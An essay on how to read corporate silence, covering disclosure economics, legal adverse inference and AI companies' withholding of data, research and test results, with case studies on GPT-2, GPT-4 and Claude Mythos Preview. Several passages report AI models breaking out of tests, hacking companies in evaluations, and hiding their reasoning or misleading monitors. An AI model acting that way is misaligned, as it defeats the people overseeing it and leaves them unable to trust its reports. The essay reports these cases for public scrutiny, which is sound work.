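Grossman's remedy is a warranty. It is hard to inspect how well a car was built but easy to see whether it breaks down, so a maker who is confident in the car can promise to pay if it does. Buyers can then treat a refusal to offer a warranty as a kind of silence and draw the usual conclusion. Warranties suit common, visible failures, but would do less for a rare disaster whose costs exceeded what the company could pay.

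For silence to be a warning sign, the seller must also care what the audience thinks. Smith notes that a manager who is indifferent to the share price has no reason to disclose good news to investors. Similarly, a company whose customers buy on price and speed may not bother to publish even excellent safety results.

*Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) reports a laboratory game that ruled out other reasons for silence. A sender learned a number from 1 to 5 and either showed it to a receiver or showed nothing. The receiver then guessed the number, earning more for an accurate guess, while the sender earned more for a high one. Disclosure was free, lying was impossible, and the receiver knew that the sender had seen the number. Senders should therefore have shown every number above 1, and receivers should have taken silence to mean 1, but receivers weren't suspicious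 enough.

In the experiment, senders showed high numbers and hid low ones, and many receivers who were shown nothing guessed too high. Senders' expectations about receivers were accurate on average, and those who expected higher guesses withheld more. If receivers guess 2 when shown nothing, for instance, a sender with a 1 gains by hiding it. Receivers remained too trusting unless they got repeated feedback on their guesses, which most people who read company announcements don't get.

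Consumers outside the laboratory seem to make similar mistakes. Alexander Brown, Colin Camerer and Dan Lovallo found that films American studios released without first showing them to critics tended to be worse than average, yet earned more than similar films that critics had seen in advance. Before the United States made nutrition labels compulsory, makers of low-fat salad dressing generally printed the fat content, while makers of fattier dressings mostly did not. Alan Mathios found that the unlabelled dressings varied considerably in fat content and that sales of the fattiest fell once every bottle carried a label, which suggests that shoppers had not assumed the worst about a missing label.

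A careful reader can learn something from silence even when everyone else is gullible. In the number game, a reader who knows that senders usually hide low numbers would guess low when shown nothing. She shouldn't assume the number is 1, though, because with a trusting audience, some senders with middling numbers can also stay silent without arousing suspicion.

### How courts treat missing evidence

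Judges have dealt with this problem for centuries. In *Armory v Delamirie*, a 1722 English case, a chimney sweep's boy found a jewel and took it to a goldsmith's shop, where the apprentice removed the stones and refused to return them. The judge told the jury that unless the goldsmith produced the jewel, they should presume it was of the finest quality and set the damages accordingly. Like Grossman's buyers, the jury was to assume whatever was worst for the party withholding the evidence.

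Lawyers now call this an adverse inference. Courts attach conditions to it that roughly match those of the unravelling argument. A judge usually wants to know that the evidence existed, and that the party controlled it and had no good excuse for not producing it. American federal courts have been stricter about lost electronic records since 2015. A judge can tell the jury to presume that the records were unfavourable only after finding that the party intended to deprive its opponent of them. Carelessness isn't enough, presumably because careless people lose helpful records as well as harmful ones.

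A privilege is a legal right to withhold evidence that a court could otherwise demand. English and American courts generally draw no adverse inference when a client keeps a lawyer's advice confidential. American patent courts once let juries infer that a company withholding its lawyers' opinion had received an unfavorable one, but the federal appeals court for patent cases ended the practice in 2004. The main worry is that people would stop being candid with their lawyers if keeping the advice confidential could later be held against them. This policy reason leaves open how informative the silence is.

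Under the right against self-incrimination, the prosecutor in an American criminal trial may not invite the jury to treat the defendant's refusal to testify as a sign of guilt. In a civil case, the jury may be allowed to count the same kind of refusal against him. Silence is not obviously better evidence in one type of case than in the other, but a mistaken inference can send a criminal defendant to prison.

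A privilege to withhold evidence can also conceal what the other side suspects. In 1948 an American B-29 bomber crashed while testing secret equipment, and the widows of three civilians on board sued the government. The Air Force refused to hand over its accident report, citing national security, and in 1953 the Supreme Court upheld the refusal without reading the report. The daughter of one of the dead men found a declassified copy in 2000. It contained little about the secret equipment, but it recorded that the Air Force had failed to fit heat shields that its own orders required. An appeals court later declined to reopen the case. National security can be a legitimate reason for secrecy, but judges who had not seen the report could not tell whether it applied.

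Trade secrets, the closest legal parallel to proprietary evidence, get weaker protection. American judges often order a company to disclose them, while restricting who can see them. The court then has less need to guess what the company's silence means. The public has no such power to order disclosure.

Courts are particularly wary of litigants who reveal confidential material selectively. A company can usually keep all of its lawyers' advice private. But if it discloses the helpful part, it may have to disclose the rest of the advice on the same subject, if fairness requires the court to consider them together.

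### Blanket and selective secrecy

The courts' distinction makes sense in terms of likelihood ratios. When nearly every company in an industry withholds a certain kind of evidence, as most AI developers do with their training code, silence is only weak evidence that a company is unsound.

A sound company may even prefer a rule of total silence. Smith points out that in Verrecchia's model, disclosure doesn't change a company's price on average, because the losses from staying silent about bad news offset the gains from revealing good news. But each disclosure has a cost, so a company that could bind itself before learning its results would choose never to disclose. A rule adopted at that stage can't depend on the results, so it reveals little about them, though it might reveal that the company expected bad ones.

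Secrecy is far more informative when a company chooses it after seeing the results. In the antidepressant trials that Erick Turner traced, companies were roughly 23 times as likely to leave a disappointing trial unpublished as a positive one. If disappointing and positive results were equally likely beforehand, someone who learned that a company had run one of these trials and never published it should have been about 96% sure that the result was disappointing. But without the regulator's files, that person probably wouldn't have known about the trial.

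Outsiders can see one kind of selective secrecy without access to a company's internal files. If a company has published a particular result for several products in a row and omits it for the next one, anyone who compares the documents can see the gap. The usual excuses are also weaker in this case. The company has shown that it can run the test, so outsiders have less reason to think that no result exists, and it accepted the drawbacks of publishing before.

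Suppose, with invented numbers, that companies with good results drop a regular disclosure 10% of the time, perhaps because the test is out of date or the person responsible has left. Companies with bad results drop it 60% of the time. The likelihood ratio is 6, so a reader who starts at even odds and sees the disclosure dropped should be 86% confident that the result was bad.

However, the cost of disclosing can change while the results stay the same. Take a company worth 40 in the earlier example. At a disclosure cost of 10, the threshold is 20, so the company publishes. Then a serious rival appears who could exploit the information, which raises the cost to 30 and the threshold to 60. The company goes silent although its value hasn't changed, and outsiders who haven't noticed the rival will conclude that its value has fallen below 20. Bird, an economist at Tel Aviv University, has modelled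 disclosure over several periods with uncertain costs. Most real audiences face a situation closer to this than to a single decision with a cost that everyone knows.

This innocent explanation can make a dropped disclosure much weaker evidence of a bad result. If the new rival leads 50% of companies with good results and 70% of those with bad results to stop publishing, the likelihood ratio falls from 6 to 1.4. The reader who started at even odds should then be only 58% confident that the result was bad.

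Outsiders can look for signs of which explanation is right. If the whole industry stops publishing something in the same month, a shared cause such as a new law is more likely than a sudden run of bad results. If a company says it withholds details because of competitors but still publishes others that would help them more, its explanation is less convincing. Zhu, in slides on Verrecchia's paper, notes that the competitive harm from releasing information may decline over time, in which case a company should become willing to release what it once withheld. Continued silence about a product that nobody sells any more is therefore harder to attribute to competition.

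Two large companies that stopped reporting a figure had quite different results afterwards. In November 2018, Apple announced that it would stop reporting how many iPhones it sold, saying that quarterly unit sales no longer reflected the strength of its business. Two months later it cut its revenue forecast, largely because of weak iPhone sales in China, and iPhone revenue for the holiday quarter was 15% lower than a year earlier. In April 2024, Netflix announced that it would stop reporting its number of subscribers, for a similar reason, and its shares fell by about 9% the next day. But Netflix gave a year's notice and kept publishing the figure in the meantime. In the last quarter it reported, it added about 19 million subscribers, its largest quarterly gain ever.

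## What do AI companies withhold, and what may insiders say?

Nearly every leading AI developer withholds its training data. Companies differ more in how much they publish about their research, safety tests and incidents, so withholding that information can be a more informative sign. Employees have seen much of this evidence, but their contracts limit what they can say about it.

### Evidence the companies keep

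The most capable models mostly have closed weights. In a ranking from 1 September 2026 in Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), closed models take the top four places and open ones the next four. Suppose the developer of a closed model reports that its researchers examined the model's inner workings and found no sign that it was concealing its aims. Nobody outside the company can repeat the examination, because it requires the weights and not just the model's answers. Open weights would let outsiders repeat it, but they don't reveal how the developer trained the model. Mozilla looked at sixteen notable open releases, and none came with the account of the training data that the standard definition of open-source AI requires.

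A model's high score on a benchmark (a standard set of test questions) may partly reflect memorization if the training data included the questions or close copies of them. Wan and colleagues found that 12 of 13 developers published results on their models' capabilities, but none adequately disclosed how much the tests overlapped with the training data. Only AI21 Labs and IBM released the code and prompts that outsiders would need to repeat the tests.

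Ten of the 13 developers disclosed nothing about the energy and water used, or the carbon emitted, in building their models. Some companies publish the environmental impact of a typical query. Even if that figure is accurate, calculating a model's total footprint also requires the energy used in training and the number of queries, and no company in the study published detailed statistics on how much people used its main model.

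Developers also run models internally before releasing them, and may never release some. On 30 September 2026, Google said it would keep its most powerful model, Gemini 4 Argon, from the general public for now, as Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports. When a company says a model is too risky for general release, most people can't test that claim by trying the model.

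Internal use also complicates safety claims about publicly available models. Alan Chan, a researcher at the think tank GovAI, told reporters in September 2026 that companies often run models internally without key safeguards, so their published safety tests may not reflect how they use the models themselves. Gioino (2026), in *'We can't trust them completely'*, notes that Chan did not tie missing safeguards to a specific incident. But OpenAI has said that it deliberately left safeguards off in the July test during which its AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. Anthropic has similarly admitted that when Claude models hacked three companies in its tests, it was not using the safety monitoring that it applies to the public versions. A system card can therefore describe a product's safeguards accurately and still mislead readers about how the developer runs the model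 in-house.

Companies also hold most of the records of misuse and accidents. For its *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026), Partnership on AI, a non-profit coalition, reviewed more than 150 documents from 13 organizations. It found that the public knows more than ever about how people use AI, but doesn't know how common serious incidents and other harms are. If a company announces that it has banned a thousand accounts for misuse, readers can't tell whether it caught nearly all the offenders or very few. Some companies volunteer details. In September 2026, OpenAI introduced a framework for reporting cases in which its models misbehaved and published reports on six new incidents, though only OpenAI could say how many cases it left out.

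### Measuring what companies disclose

Wan and colleagues' index is the most systematic public measure of this secrecy. Its latest edition, from December 2025, has 100 indicators, and a developer gets one point for each on which it discloses enough about its main model. Thirty-four indicators cover the data, computing power and other resources used to build the model, 30 cover the model itself and its release, and 36 cover its use and effects. Two researchers scored each company separately and agreed on 89% of the 1,300 judgments. They then settled their differences and let the companies respond, which raised scores by almost 10 points on average.

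A point means a company has disclosed something, not that the information is true or reassuring. A company can even earn a point by explaining clearly that a contract forbids disclosure.

IBM scored 95, the highest score in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney tied for last with 14. Anthropic scored 46, Google 41 and OpenAI 35. On average, companies earned only 15% of the points for describing properties of their training data, such as its size and languages. They earned 25% for data on usage, 26% for computing power and 29% for the model's impact on society, but 69% for their rules on acceptable use, which most companies publish anyway.

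The researchers conclude that transparency depends mainly on how much a company values it, since IBM is in the same industry and disclosed nearly everything. That seems partly right, but IBM sells mainly to businesses, which have reasons to ask about training data, and it estimated the total cost of one of its models at $10 million. A company that has spent far more on a leading model may have more to lose by explaining its methods.

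The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to just under 41 in 2025, but this overstates how much companies changed. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project's web page, explains that the indicators changed for the first time in 2025. Only 9 of the 100 stayed the same, while 55 were new, and the researchers made several of the others stricter. For example, a company could previously earn a point by describing its model's capabilities in very general terms, but now it has to list the capabilities it specifically trained the model to have.

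The set of companies also changed. Four of the 13 in the 2025 edition were new, and they averaged less than 22 points. The average for the nine companies in both editions fell from about 55 to 49, which is roughly a third of the headline drop. Even those nine were scored on mostly different questions in the two editions.

Better evidence of a decline comes from what particular companies stopped disclosing. AI21 Labs published the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions of its 2024 model but not of the next one. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) adds that Meta released no technical report for Llama 4, and that Google was so late with its documents for Gemini 2.5 that British lawmakers questioned whether it was keeping its public commitments. Companies also became less willing to take part in the index. Of those the researchers contacted, 74% agreed to submit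 a report in 2024 and 30% in 2025.

A dropped disclosure can be a sign of bad news, but that suspicion doesn't fit every case here. AI21 Labs stopped publishing three figures but still had the third-highest score in 2025, so it would be odd to treat it as especially secretive.

### Research that stays inside

In April 2025, the *Financial Times* reported that Google DeepMind had made it harder for its scientists to publish. In *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, Nolan (2026) describes the changes as a tougher internal review and a six-month embargo on some strategically sensitive papers about generative AI. The newspaper's account drew on seven current and former DeepMind scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). DeepMind replied that it remained committed to publishing and was updating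 its policies so its teams could keep contributing to the wider field.

An embargo that applies to a whole topic reveals little about any particular paper, because it delays good and bad results alike. Researchers also alleged, more seriously, that DeepMind held back work showing its own models performing worse. But Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* reports that research exposing weaknesses in OpenAI's models was also held back. If that is right, DeepMind had some motive besides hiding bad news about itself, perhaps avoiding a public quarrel with a rival.

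OpenAI has faced a similar accusation about its economic research. In December 2025, WIRED reported that the company had become reluctant to publish findings on economic harm that AI might do, such as job losses. WIRED's four anonymous sources said this reluctance had contributed to at least two departures. One of those who left, the data scientist Tom Cunningham, wrote in an internal message that the team was in effect becoming an advocacy arm of the company, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light*. OpenAI said it had only expanded the team's scope, according to beSpacific's *OpenAI Staffer Quits, Alleging Company's Economic Research Is Drifting Into AI Advocacy*.

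Miles Brundage, who had led OpenAI's policy research, made an earlier, milder complaint when he left in October 2024. He said he found it hard to publish on all the topics he cared about because the company was so prominent that people reviewed its publications from many angles. Slow, cautious review could block a paper even if nobody decided to suppress its conclusion.

Outsiders can't settle these disputes, because they have nothing like the regulator's files that Erick Turner used to study antidepressant trials. Neither company publishes a record of which papers its researchers proposed and what happened to them. The public hears mainly from people whose papers a company stopped, and some of those papers may not have been very good.

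Still, the allegations are a reason to be careful with the research that does come out. OpenAI's economists published a finding that AI could save the average worker 40 to 60 minutes a day. If the company tends not to publish findings about lost jobs, someone who relied on its research would come away too optimistic about AI's economic effects, even if this estimate and all its other published findings were sound.

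### Contracts and dismissals

A nondisclosure agreement restricts sharing confidential information, whether or not it is flattering to the company. A non-disparagement agreement forbids criticism of the company, even if the criticism is true and uses only public facts. Suppose ten people leave a company, six alarmed by what they saw and four reassured. If all ten obey a non-disparagement agreement, the public may hear only from the four who were reassured. Praise, even when sincere, is therefore weak evidence if it comes from people who aren't free to criticize.

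In May 2024, the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to sign a lifelong non-disparagement agreement that they were not allowed to mention. Those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. The practice went back to at least 2019. It came to light after Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly, refused to sign, even though he expected this to cost his family about 85% of its net worth.

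OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologized and said he had not known about the threat to people's shares. Vox then published company documents that contained such terms and had his signature. OpenAI said it had never taken back anyone's earned shares, and it released most former employees from the non-disparagement terms. Kokotajlo could now criticize the company, but he still had to keep its secrets.

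The following month, 13 current and former employees of AI companies, 11 of them from OpenAI, published an open letter calling for a "right to warn". They asked companies to drop non-disparagement agreements, let staff raise concerns anonymously with the board and regulators, and allow open criticism as long as it did not reveal trade secrets. They also asked companies not to punish people who publicly revealed confidential information about risks after other channels had failed. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws were not enough because those laws mostly protect reports of illegal conduct, and many of the risks that worried them were not illegal. Six of the 13 signed anonymously, including all four who still worked at OpenAI.

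In November 2026, the *Washington Post* reported that staff at Google DeepMind in London were protesting against a similar contract term, a non-disparagement clause with no end date. *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that dozens of employees had joined an internal discussion of the clause. Google says that it does not apply the clause to former employees and has already changed the contracts of new hires, but Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind* (2026) reports that the older contracts remain in dispute. One employee told the *Post* that the clause intimidated people even if Google could not enforce it. That seems plausible, since few people want to risk a court case over whether a clause is valid.

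People can also lose their jobs for sharing confidential information. On 1 October 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it had dismissed three safety researchers for breaking its rules on sensitive information. *OpenAI dismisses three safety researchers accused of sharing confidential material* (Riley, 2026) summarizes a *Wall Street Journal* report that they had allegedly given confidential material to an outside AI safety organization. OpenAI said the three had gone outside established procedures and broken the trust that its work depends on, but it did not indicate what they had shared. The researchers later said that their dismissal could discourage colleagues from raising concerns or working with independent experts (*OpenAI Fires Three AI Safety Researchers*, International Business Times UK, 2026).

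It is hard to say who was in the right without knowing what the researchers shared. Any company that handles dangerous information needs to be able to dismiss people who share it carelessly. But employees deciding whether to talk to an outsider will notice the dismissals, whether or not they were justified. Anthropic and OpenAI have also sought considerable control over what their outside evaluators publish, according to Reuters reporting relayed by Stan (2026) in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*.

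Not all insiders are intimidated. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) describes elite researchers leading a revolt within their own companies. Researchers whom rivals want to hire can presumably take more risks than junior colleagues.

### What the law protects

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, was an early attempt to protect whistleblowers at the companies that build the most advanced AI models. These companies may not use contracts to stop certain employees from reporting a danger, or punish them for doing so. The protection applies if the employee has reasonable cause to believe that the company is violating SB 53, or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is, roughly, one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage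 in a single incident. The largest developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, give monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and inform senior management of the reports every quarter.

The law's special protections cover only employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of serious safety incidents. They apply when those employees report to the state's attorney general, the federal authorities, or people in the company with the power to deal with the problem, but not when they report to journalists or independent safety organizations.

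SB 53 would therefore do little for many of the people in this section. An economist who thought OpenAI was burying research on lost jobs would probably not be covered, because she doesn't manage safety incidents and the law doesn't count unemployment as a catastrophic risk. The three dismissed researchers may have held jobs that the law covers, but it does not protect sending material to an outside safety group, even if the material concerned a real catastrophic risk. Older California law protects employees in general when they report illegal conduct to the authorities.

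European law is broader in some ways. Since August 2026, the European Union's general whistleblower protections have covered reports of breaches of its AI Act. They extend to contractors and former staff, and a company can't remove them by contract. They can also protect someone who goes public, for instance if the authorities fail to act on a report in time or the public is in imminent danger. But the person must reasonably believe that the law has been or is likely to be broken, so reporting a reckless but lawful decision may not qualify.

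Britain, where the DeepMind staff work, also refuses to enforce contract terms that would stop a worker from making a legally protected disclosure. Someone who reports a danger to health and safety may therefore be protected despite the non-disparagement clause, although the conditions for going to the press are much stricter. The clause could still restrict a researcher who only wants to say publicly that her employer is moving too fast.

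### How much can a listener learn?

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 50% chance that a company is hiding a serious safety problem. Suppose also that an insider who is free to talk would reveal such a problem half the time and would never invent one. If she says nothing, the reader should lower the estimate to 33%. But if her contract and fear for her career reduce her chance of revealing a problem to 5%, her silence should lower the estimate only to 49%, because alarmed employees would then stay silent almost as often as contented ones.

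Even if ten such insiders each decided independently to stay silent, the reader should still put the chance of a problem at about 37%. The estimate should be higher in practice, because colleagues with the same employer and similar contracts don't decide independently. A lack of complaints from employees is therefore weak evidence that there is no problem.

Insiders who speak publicly are disproportionately people with strong convictions, enough money to take the risk, or another job to go to. When they speak under their own names, they also tend to avoid confidential evidence. Tech Brew (2026) describes two public resignations from February 2026. Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI over its decision to put advertisements in ChatGPT, which was already public. Mrinank Sharma, who had led a safety team at Anthropic, wrote of constant pressure to set aside what matters most. Both statements give outsiders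 some sense of how the companies looked from inside, but neither includes a test result they could examine.

Anonymous sources can be more specific. *AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 24 November 2026) cited more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI. They said many employees no longer believed the companies could safely release their most powerful internal models. Some of these models had become difficult or impossible to contain in tests, and some hid their reasoning or gave monitors a false account of it. Several employees of leading AI companies said executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were.

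Some of this fits what is public. An unreleased version of Claude helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics, so the companies almost certainly have very powerful internal models. The break-in at Hugging Face shows that at least some models have escaped their tests. The companies did not dismiss the concerns in their replies to Mills. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and that it had delayed part of a recent model's training to improve security.

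The claim about "many employees" is much harder to assess. Two dozen sources are enough to show that the worry is real and not just one disgruntled person's complaint. But a reporter could find two dozen worried people whether 50 people at a company were worried or 2,000. Some of the sources may not have worked at the two companies, and some may have been repeating what the same few colleagues told them.

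The sources' motives could make their warnings more or less credible. Employees who own shares could lose money if their company never released its best models, which suggests that the warnings are sincere. But a story about models too powerful to release also advertises the company's technical lead. Anonymity let the sources speak, but it also prevents readers from weighing these motives for any particular person.

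### "You would agree if you saw what I have seen"

People who can't reveal their evidence sometimes argue that anyone who had seen it would agree with them. This argument deserves some weight if the person making it really has seen the evidence. Access is half of what Anderson means by expertise, and an employee who has observed an unreleased model may know things that no outside professor does.

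An insider who appeals to evidence she can't share makes two claims. The first is that she has seen important evidence, which a listener can partly judge from her job and her record of honesty. Kokotajlo's willingness to give up most of his family's wealth is a good reason to think he was sincere. The second is that the evidence would also persuade the listener, and the speaker's sincerity does little to show this. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American and British leaders said that intelligence they could not fully publish showed Iraq had banned weapons. Many of them probably believed it, but inspectors later found no stockpiles.

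Agreement among insiders would be more persuasive if they had started with different views. People who expect AI to become extremely powerful are more likely to join a company trying to build it, and may interpret ambiguous results as support for that expectation. A sceptic who joined and changed her mind after seeing the internal evidence would be a more credible witness. So would someone whose earlier warnings about secret evidence proved right when the evidence became public.

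Some of Mills's insider sources thought the problem of controlling the most advanced models could be solved. Others were not convinced and wanted the companies to stop training new models. They may not all have seen the same evidence. But if people with access to the companies' internal results disagree this much, an insider on either side should be less confident that an outsider who saw those results would agree with her.

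As it stands, the appeal can't be tested. If an outsider remains unconvinced, the speaker can reply that the outsider hasn't seen the evidence. If another insider disagrees, the speaker can say that he missed the important part or wants to protect the value of his shares. An executive who finds the internal tests reassuring can make the same appeal as a researcher who finds them terrifying, and a listener who knows nothing else about either person has no reason to believe one over the other.

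An insider can give outsiders something to check by predicting an event they will be able to see. If she predicts that a certain kind of model will break out of a test within a year and that the company will have to admit it, outsiders can eventually find out whether she was right. But her contract may forbid even a prediction like this, and by the time it comes true, it may be too late for the warning to be useful.

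## Which reasons for withholding are good ones?

Anderson excuses a refusal to share data when there is a good reason, and AI companies can offer at least five: rivals would copy their methods, criminals would misuse the information, users expect privacy, attackers would learn how to get past the company's defences, and disclosure would invite lawsuits. Each can justify some secrecy, but often less than a company wants.

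### What each reason can justify

Competition justifies withholding methods, such as the choice of training data or a trick for using chips efficiently. A company spends a great deal learning how to build a good model, and companies will spend less on research if they expect rivals to copy their methods cheaply. Since a company can't publish its methods without rivals reading them, it may withhold them from the public too. Competition is a much weaker reason for withholding test results, because nobody can build a better model just by learning that this one often invents legal citations. The company might lose sales to rivals if it published those results, but it would lose them because customers had learned the truth about its product.

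Preventing misuse can be a good reason to withhold a set of questions about growing a pathogen, an unpatched software flaw, or a whole model. It is a good reason if the item would give real help to someone who wants to do serious harm, that person couldn't easily get the same help elsewhere, and the likely harm outweighs the good that other people would do with the item. A company may then keep the item from anyone it hasn't vetted.

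The privacy argument is that people tell chatbots about their illnesses and marriages on the understanding that strangers won't read the conversations, and that removing names doesn't reliably protect them. In 2006 AOL published the search queries of about 650,000 users, with numbers in place of their names. Within days, the *New York Times* had traced one number to a widow in Georgia. A company may therefore withhold conversations from the public, and from researchers who can't protect them. But privacy is no reason to withhold totals, because a figure such as the number of conversations in which a model encouraged self-harm doesn't identify anyone.

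Security can justify withholding some details of a company's own defences. Someone who knows exactly how a filter detects dangerous requests can word a request to avoid it, and someone who steals a model's weights can run it without the filter. Cryptographers have distrusted this kind of argument since 1883, when Auguste Kerckhoffs proposed that a cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. AI filters don't meet that standard yet, so some secrecy about how they work is reasonable. The company should keep the weights and the filter's exact rules from anyone who doesn't need them for their job. It should still disclose whether the filter failed its tests, although it may need time to fix a failure first.

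A company can argue that plaintiffs could use whatever it publishes, and that it has no duty to help them build their case. The legal risk is real. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion after a judge ruled that the law did not excuse its collection of pirated books. A company may therefore keep legally sensitive records from likely opponents until a court orders otherwise. But this reason for withholding gets stronger as the hidden facts get worse, so a reader who hears it should become more suspicious. The increase should be slight, because innocent companies get sued too, and some have signed contracts with data suppliers that forbid disclosure.

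### Four tests of a reason

A reason can be genuine and still be a poor excuse for a particular refusal. Four questions help to separate the two:

- Does the reason cover this item, or only something near it?
- Does it also rule out showing the item to a vetted outsider in confidence?
- Does the company apply it alike to flattering and unflattering results?
- Does it lapse with time?

A company that withholds hazardous biology questions may also withhold the model's score on them, even though the score itself is seldom hazardous.

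Most of the five reasons allow confidential access. An auditor who doesn't build models is not a competitor, and a biosecurity expert is unlikely to misuse a pathogen test. Even private data can sometimes be shared this way. In late 2025 a magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million ChatGPT conversations to the *New York Times* and other publishers who were suing it. OpenAI objected that this would invade its users' privacy, but the judge thought that removing identifying details and restricting who could read the conversations would protect users. Legal exposure is the exception, since an outsider's notes may become evidence in court.

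The question about flattering results is the most useful for laypeople, because they can compare what a company publishes about its successes and its failures. If a company describes a dangerous test in detail because the model behaved well, it can't easily claim that a similar test in which the model behaved badly is too dangerous to describe.

Some good reasons for withholding never expire. A method for making a pathogen more contagious, for example, stays dangerous. Other reasons are temporary, since a software flaw is dangerous mainly until users install a fix, and a training method loses its commercial value once everybody has a better one. A company can make such a reason more credible by naming in advance the date or event that will end the secrecy.

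### Two precedents from OpenAI

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write several coherent paragraphs. *Better language models and their implications* (2019) explained that the company was withholding the full model, its dataset and its training code because people might use them to mass-produce fake news, spam and impersonations. OpenAI released a technical paper and a much smaller model. It called the decision an experiment and admitted that it wasn't sure the decision was right. The digital-rights group EFF criticized the company for hinting at dangers without supporting evidence.

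OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-2 does fairly well on the tests. Its reason for withholding fitted what it withheld, since anyone with the code and data could have rebuilt the model. By May, OpenAI was sharing the full model with outside partners. It also published roughly 250,000 text samples from each size of the model, so readers could judge the full version's writing months before they could run it. The company released larger versions in stages, starting with one that was 8% of the full size, according to MIT Technology Review, and released the full model in November.

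OpenAI's *GPT-2 1.5B release* reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". The company may have exaggerated the danger, or the delay may have helped. OpenAI thought misuse would become more likely once such models wrote more reliably, and it acknowledged that determined people could build their own.

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) did worse. It gave no details of the model's size, hardware, computing power, data or training method, and cited "the competitive landscape and the safety implications" as the reasons for all these omissions. Competition could plausibly explain every omission. Safety might be a reason to withhold the training method, but it is hard to see how knowing the name of a chip would help a criminal. OpenAI promised further details to some third parties, so neither reason ruled out confidential access, but it gave no date for releasing them to the public.

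OpenAI withheld its methods but still reported bad results. It said that GPT-4 ranked in the bottom 5% on Codeforces, a site for programming contests. It also said that parts of one public benchmark had got into the training data by mistake, so it had dropped that benchmark from its results. OpenAI's report therefore gives little support to the suspicion that the company withheld its methods to hide a weak model.

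### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too good at hacking for general release. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave the model to about 50 organizations, mostly makers of important software, so that they could find and repair flaws before criminals had a similar tool. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the company's safety policy did not require the restriction, so outsiders could not check the decision against a rule written beforehand.

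In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) reported that Mythos Preview turned flaws in the Firefox browser into 181 working attacks, while Anthropic's previous best model had produced two in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview also found thousands of apparently serious flaws in other software, including one that had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Anthropic described only a few of these flaws because developers had fully repaired fewer than 1% of them. Carlini and colleagues conceded that this made some of their claims difficult to verify.

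Preventing misuse is a strong reason here, but it doesn't cover everything that Anthropic kept back.

| Withheld in April 2026 | Would publishing it help a hacker? | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| General access to the model | Yes | Anthropic released a similar model, with safeguards, in June |
| Details of unrepaired flaws | Yes, until users install repairs | Anthropic publishes details as each deadline passes |
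| Overall rate of false alarms | Hardly | Anthropic published a partial figure in May |
| Exact make-up of the training data | Hardly | Anthropic called it a "proprietary mix" and set no date for saying more |

Critics objected most to the missing false-alarm rate. A model that finds a thousand real flaws along with a hundred thousand imaginary ones is much less useful to an attacker or a defender. In Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier and his co-author David Lie approved of Anthropic's caution but complained that it had shown the public only a "highlight reel". Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer, objected more strongly in AI Now Institute's *Safety first puts Anthropic ahead in game of AI spin* that Anthropic had offered no comparison with existing security tools and was using safety to justify preventing independent experts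 from checking its claims.

Khlaaf was right about the missing figures, but some independent experts did have access, so the danger of misuse did not rule out confidential testing. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, reports that the model completed 73% of the institute's expert-level hacking tasks. It was also the first model to finish the institute's simulated 32-step attack on a company network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. The simulation had no defenders, so the institute could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-protected company.

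Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from 22 May, supplied some of the missing information. Reviewers, nearly all from outside security firms, examined 1,752 flaws that the model had rated high or critical and found that 90.6% were real, but only 62.4% deserved one of those two ratings. In April, contractors had agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of 198 reports. The two figures don't measure quite the same thing, but anyone who had relied on the April one would probably have expected a better result in May. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing the less flattering figure. However, Schneier and Lie had asked for the rate in the model's unfiltered output, and the May figure may not be that, because in the procedure that Carlini and colleagues describe, the model reviews its own reports and discards weak ones before any human sees them.

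*Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (11 June 2026), by the independent research group Epoch AI, assessed what the public evidence supported. It treated finding a flaw separately from building an attack that exploits it. For building attacks, Epoch combined about fifteen benchmarks and estimated that Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the trend (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months). OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Epoch concluded that Mythos Preview was clearly a major advance in building attacks.

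The evidence on finding flaws was less clear. Reports of serious flaws from 21 notable organizations were 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Project Glasswing included up to $100 million in credits for using the model, so organizations may have found more flaws because they were searching much harder. In curl, which had already been heavily checked, including with other AI tools, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. A security start-up claimed that small, freely available models could recognize several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased, although recognizing a known flaw may be much easier than finding a new one.

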